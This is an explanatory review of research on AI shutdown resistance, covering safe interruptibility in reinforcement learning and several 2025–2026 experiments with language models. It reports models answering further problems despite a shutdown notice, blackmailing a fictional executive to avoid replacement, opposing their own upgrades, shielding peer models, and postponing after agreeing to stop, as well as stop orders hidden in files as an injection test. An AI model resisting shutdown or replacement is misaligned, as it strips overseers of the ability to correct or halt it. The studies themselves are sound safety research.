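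### Leaving interruptions out of the lesson

In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed changing what the agent learns from while leaving its objective the same. They were concerned that an agent people repeatedly interrupt during training, for example by taking over its controls for a while, might learn to avoid the places where interruptions happen.

Suppose the robot can pot 6 plants an hour at the north bench or 10 at the south bench, but half the time the owner needs the south bench and makes the robot wait for the hour. Some learning methods, such as SARSA, update their estimates using the action the robot actually takes next, even if the owner forced it. With SARSA, the estimate for going to the south bench averages 5 plants, so the robot learns to stay at the north bench.

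Q-learning uses the best next action instead. At the south bench, the best action is potting, which is worth 10, so the robot keeps going there however often the owner interrupts it. Orseau and Armstrong call such a method *safely interruptible*. SARSA also becomes safely interruptible if it uses the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

Jan Leike and others tested the idea in 2017 on a small grid. An agent trained with Rainbow, a form of Q-learning, allowed the interruption, as the theory predicted. An agent trained with A2C, which adjusts its behaviour according to the returns it actually gets, learned to resist it. That limits the remedy, because developers often train language models with methods closer to A2C.

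It also suits a pause better than a permanent shutdown, because after a pause Q-learning has a next action to evaluate. If the program records a shutdown as a termination, Q-learning learns from the zero that follows, as any other method would, so the trainer has to record the shutdown as a truncation. Even then, an agent that plans ahead could work out what the switch does from a manual, without being interrupted.

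### What these remedies cost

Thorstad argues that some remedies for shutdown resistance carry a high "safety tax", meaning that they make agents safer by making them worse at their jobs. He applies this to POST-agents. If a short game offers 1 coin and a long game offers 99, an ordinary agent takes the long game, while a POST-agent picks a length at random and averages 50 coins. If the long game offers 999, the POST-agent averages 500, and the gap between the two agents can grow without limit.

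The measure of usefulness in these experiments doesn't count this loss, because it compares each agent's result only with the best possible result at the length the agent chose. Both agents here would get the maximum score. Thorstad compares the POST-agent to someone who decides not to pay taxes because they would rather have the money whether or not they are in jail, overlooking that not paying makes jail more likely. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

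The other remedies also have drawbacks. A robot scored on how many plants it saves will switch itself off if it knows about its oil leak, because shutting down saves 90 plants and staying on saves 20. Under Armstrong's correction, being off scores only 20, the same as staying on, so the robot has no reason to switch itself off, and 70 plants may die. The robot trained with Q-learning averages 5 plants an hour at the south bench when it could have averaged 6 at the north. Goldstein and Robinson accept that manipulation could make a shutdown-seeking agent less useful. They suggest using such agents to test a development process before building and deploying agents with other goals, though those later agents would have no tripwire.

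Thornley's account of Neutrality+ answers much of Thorstad's charge. The agent tosses a coin when it knows exactly how long each option will let it run. An agent at work in the world rarely knows that, so it chooses between options that could each lead to a short run or a long one. It then behaves much as a person might if they were certain that nothing they did could change their chance of dying on any given day. That person would still have reasons to work and plan. The neutral robot in the greenhouse pots as many plants as it can by noon and carries on until evening if nobody stops it.

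The neutral robot does give up the gains from making its own run longer. If the owner provides a button for the robot to press when it needs more time, it won't go out of its way to press it, so she will have to extend the run herself. But any agent that lets people switch it off gives up some of these gains. The neutral robot expects 45 plants and its rival expects 56, but the rival gets the extra 11 by tampering with the switch.

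## Do experiments show what language models score?

Developers train a large language model to predict text and then to give answers that earn a reward. They don't write in a score for being off, and no one can read a utility function out of the trained network. Researchers therefore have to infer how the model scores being off from what it does when someone tries to stop it.

The greenhouse example shows why this is hard. When there are still plants to pot and the colleague is slow, the robot that counts every plant blocks the switch, and so does the survival robot, which counts only the steps it runs. The two would behave differently if all the plants were already potted, or if the colleague could finish the job equally well.

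A language model might also resist shutdown because its instructions conflict. If the user has told it both to finish a task and to allow shutdown, it may be unclear which instruction takes priority.

| When the order to stop arrives | Model that cares only about the task | Model that follows instructions | Model that values running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task unfinished, priority unclear | Has reason to resist | May resist | Has reason to resist |
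| Task already finished | No reason | No reason | Has reason to resist |
| Equally good successor will finish the task | No reason | No reason | Has reason to resist |
| Task unfinished, stopping clearly comes first | Has reason to resist | Stops | Has reason to resist |

The table treats each objective as the only one the model has. A model that valued running a little and following instructions much more would reliably stop in every situation but the first. So full compliance in those situations can show only that any value the model places on running is too small to change its behavior there.

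### A shutdown notice between maths problems

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an independent research group, ran the best-known test. As Thorstad describes it, they gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a notice that requesting the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

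The rates changed a great deal when the user's message included an instruction to allow shutdown. GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted in 2 per cent of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 per cent. Adding that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67 per cent. Giving shutdown priority over every other instruction lowered it to 2 per cent. An agent that believed the notice and treated shutdown as ruin would have resisted regardless of the message.

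Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, puts Grok 4's rate of shutdown resistance at about 90 per cent under strengthened instructions, which is hard to reconcile with Thorstad's numbers. Chin also reports that models resisted more when told they would never run again. An objective of continuing to run would explain that, but so could an objective of finishing the maths problems, since a model that never runs again can't return to them.

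Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued in 2025 that models failed to comply because the instructions were unclear. In their version of the test, a model counted as complying only if it requested the next problem straight away. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 7 per cent of runs under the original instructions, and in 84 per cent when the instructions warned it to allow a shutdown. Its written reasoning often mentioned the risk of losing answers it had not yet submitted, and sometimes raised the possibility that the notice was part of the puzzle.

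The team then made clear that shutdown took priority and, as Thorstad reports, told the models that requesting the next problem would trigger it. Resistance disappeared in all three models tested. It did not return when the team added that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one.

In another test, the order to shut down came after the model had finished the task and handed in its answers. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs, and o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs each. Gemini's result suggests that its true rate of non-compliance under that prompt is below about 0.3 per cent.

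This is good evidence against a continuation objective strong enough to matter in this test. It is much weaker evidence against models resisting shutdown in order to finish a task, because a model that holds out until it has finished its maths is behaving like Russell's coffee robot. The disagreement is about what to conclude from the effect of the clearer instructions. The problem looks manageable if users can always put shutdown above the task with one sentence, but they may not foresee every situation that needs one, and the sentence may have less effect on a goal the model acquired in training.

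Thorstad adds that this is one study of one task, that only some maths answers were at stake, and that most of the resistance remaining after the first warning came from one model.

### Replacement by a system with the same goals

Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) removed the conflict over goals and kept only the threat of replacement. Chin describes the main experiment, in which 16 models worked inside a fictional company's email system. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down later that day. The researchers had removed less harmful options, and most of the models turned to blackmail, corporate spying or something similar in at least some runs.

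In the version without a goal conflict, the model had no assigned goal, and the emails said its replacement had the same goals and performed better. Most of the models still blackmailed the executive.

A model that cares only about results should accept this replacement, since the work would go at least as well without it. But the loss from shutdown, C, depends on what the model believes. Some models wrote that they couldn't verify the claim about the successor's goals, and a model with that doubt could put C above zero without valuing its own survival. Others reasoned that they had served the company well, so removing them must be bad for it. A few wrote that self-preservation was critical. Lynch and colleagues suspected that a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the set-up all contributed.

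The suspicion matters because, according to Chin, Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when its reasoning treated the scenario as real. Chin also reports that more recent Claude models score at or near zero on the original test, after Anthropic trained them on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI. The training may have changed how the models value being replaced, or only what they are willing to do about it.

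Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", a label for the strength and direction of the evidence rather than a probability. They rated none of the studies highly on whether its results would carry over to real use.

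### The same replacement from both sides

A model's reasons for opposing a replacement are easier to examine if it has no unfinished task. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) had 23 models judge 1,000 software upgrades. Each model judged every upgrade twice, once playing the system already in use and once playing the proposed successor. The test scores were identical both times, and the successor was better on average by up to 5 percentage points.

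The self-preservation rate is the share of upgrades that a model opposed when playing the old system and supported when playing the new one. It was above 40 per cent for 13 of the 23 models, and ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4. A model answering at random would score 25 per cent, but it would be just as likely to support an upgrade as the old system and oppose it as the new one, which almost never happened.

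Migliarini and colleagues then changed the prompt for two versions of one model, Qwen3-30B. The "Thinking" version reasons at length before it answers.

| Added to the prompt | Rate, standard version | Rate, Thinking version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| A mention of a competitor | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The successor is a fine-tuned version of the old system | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
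| You should accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

The third row fits a continuation objective that counts retrained versions as the same agent. But the Thinking version's starting rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 15 points, so some of its fall may be due to chance. A simpler explanation for the whole pattern is that the prompt assigns the model a side, and the model may argue for it as a lawyer would, without valuing that side's survival.

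The results are evidence against ruin, because the rate fell as the successor's advantage grew. An agent that treated replacement as ruin would oppose it however large the advantage was.

A low rate doesn't necessarily show good judgement. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 played itself, it accepted nearly any challenger in 51 to 100 per cent of trials, including some with lower scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its own successor in 89 per cent of trials but Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27 per cent. Migliarini and colleagues say that their rate measures choices under constraint, not underlying motives.

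Some models also seem to shield other models from shutdown, often without an explicit incentive, according to findings Yang describes in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*. A model whose objective counts only its own running time would have no reason to do this.

### Stop orders that a model can verify

A model that ignores an order to stop may do so because it doubts the order is genuine. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) cut short recordings of software work and inserted an order to stop in each. The model could then stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the digital signature that identified a trusted operator.

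The study tested seven recent models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections. Each model received the order in six wordings at ten points in each recording, making 63,000 tests in all. Models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs), 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat (recorded sessions with real developers).

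Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests in which the models had no way to check the order. In another set, they hid a stop order in files and data that the models read while working, and the right response was to carry on with the task. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Did not comply, check available | Did not comply, no check | Stopped for a hidden order |
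|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A continuation objective would give Fable 5 the same reason to keep running whether or not it could check a signature, so its change from 23 per cent to zero suggests that it doubted who was giving the order. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly all genuine orders and most of the fake ones.

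Doubt about whether the order was genuine doesn't explain every failure, since about 61 per cent of the failures on SWE-chat came after the model had received confirmation that it was. Some of the failures may be less serious than they sound, because in 18.5 per cent of those with a labelled reason, the model agreed to stop and then chose the postpone command.

One of the six wordings said that the requesting team had cancelled the task, so there was no longer any point in finishing it. This wording led to the fewest failures in all three collections, as we would expect if models resist to complete their work. On SWE-chat, the failure rate was 0.3 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent for a plain request to stop. But an emergency halt ordered by a human overseer did almost as well there, at 0.4 per cent, and it did best of all when models had no way to check the order. The wordings differ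 in several ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of having no task left.

The models' stated reasons were mostly about the order or the task. In 39 per cent of the failures on Terminal-Bench 2, the models claimed that the order looked suspicious, and in 22 per cent they claimed that the task came first. In just over half of the failures on SWE-bench Verified, they gave no reason. Another model assigned these labels, and Biyani and colleagues don't treat them as proof of what motivated the response.

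The tests also don't check whether a model tries to prevent an order to stop, so a model that persuaded its operator never to give one would get a perfect score.

### A detector for survival motives

Some researchers have tried to measure the motive directly. Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, proposes the Unified Continuation-Interest Protocol, which starts from two formal definitions. An agent with a terminal survival motive maximises the expected value of

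a₀ + γa₁ + γ²a₂ + …

where aₜ is 1 if the agent is alive at step t and 0 otherwise. An agent with an instrumental motive maximises the same sum with its ordinary reward rₜ in place of aₜ, so survival is useful only for collecting reward. The definitions coincide if the reward is 1 on every step the agent is alive, as with a constant survival bonus.

Altman tested the protocol on simple programs that move around a 10-by-10 grid containing a goal and a shutdown trap. Some programs maximised their time alive and others maximised task reward. For each of 100 steps, Altman recorded seven numbers, including the program's position, action and reward and whether it was alive. A quantum Boltzmann machine, a statistical model that runs on an ordinary computer, then encoded these records in eight hidden units.

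The main measurement is the entropy of half of those units. Altman takes a high value to mean that the two halves are closely linked, and predicts that terminal survival motives produce higher values. The survival-seeking agents averaged 0.381 higher, and Altman reports 100 per cent accuracy with 30 records of each kind.

The protocol did much worse outside those conditions. It wrongly flagged 40 per cent of agents designed to have high entropy, and between 40 and 75 per cent of agents designed to mimic survival-seeking. On a 50-by-50 grid, the gap between the two kinds of agent almost vanished, and in a one-dimensional corridor it was slightly negative.

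The method itself also has a problem. Altman wants to separate agents whose behaviour looks the same, but the protocol uses only a record of behaviour, so it would give two agents with identical records the same scores, whatever their objectives.

The second problem is that the formula for the hidden units, as printed, has a separate term for each unit and no term that connects one unit to another. The two halves are therefore independent, and the entropy of one half is the sum of the entropies of its units. The measurement may pick up some difference between the two sets of records, but that difference can't be the link between halves that Altman describes.

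Altman's one check with a language model found no difference between the two kinds of agent. Altman fed the grid records as text to DistilGPT2, a small model, and compared the model's internal activity. Even a positive result would have been about the agents on the grid, because nobody tried to shut DistilGPT2 down or measure what it valued.

### What training rewards and what a model learns

The reward that developers used in training may not show what the finished model pursues, because training uses the reward to adjust the network. Suppose a model in training earns 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 otherwise. If someone switches it off before it answers, it earns 0, the lowest reward available, but the finished model need not treat shutdown as the worst outcome.

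One model might learn to aim for correct answers, another to do what the user wants, and a third to keep working until someone accepts its answer. All three could earn the same reward in training. They would respond differently to a request to stop, but if nobody interrupts them during training, the reward doesn't favor the one that would stop.

A model might also resist shutdown without assigning any score to being off. Chin reports a suggestion from Palisade that because training on maths and coding mainly rewards the right answer, it may teach models to work around obstacles, which would include a shutdown notice.

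Training can change what models say about shutdown even when it isn't meant to reward survival. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites questionnaires by Ethan Perez and others (2023), in which models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback. In the paper's own experiments, a small model chooses between the words KEEP and STOP. The paper cautions that choosing KEEP doesn't show that the model has an objective of self-preservation.

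Biyani and colleagues tested only goals that a model receives in its instructions. They say a model might resist more strongly when pursuing a goal it acquired in training, so they recommend testing models deliberately trained to have bad goals.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) comes close to showing what language models score. Researchers trained models to treat their own continued operation as worth preserving, then tested them in 36 conversations about shutdown, replacement and similar events. The target behaviour was to argue against being shut down by pointing to unfinished work, lost context and working relationships. We would expect a model whose only objective was its task to give the same reasons.
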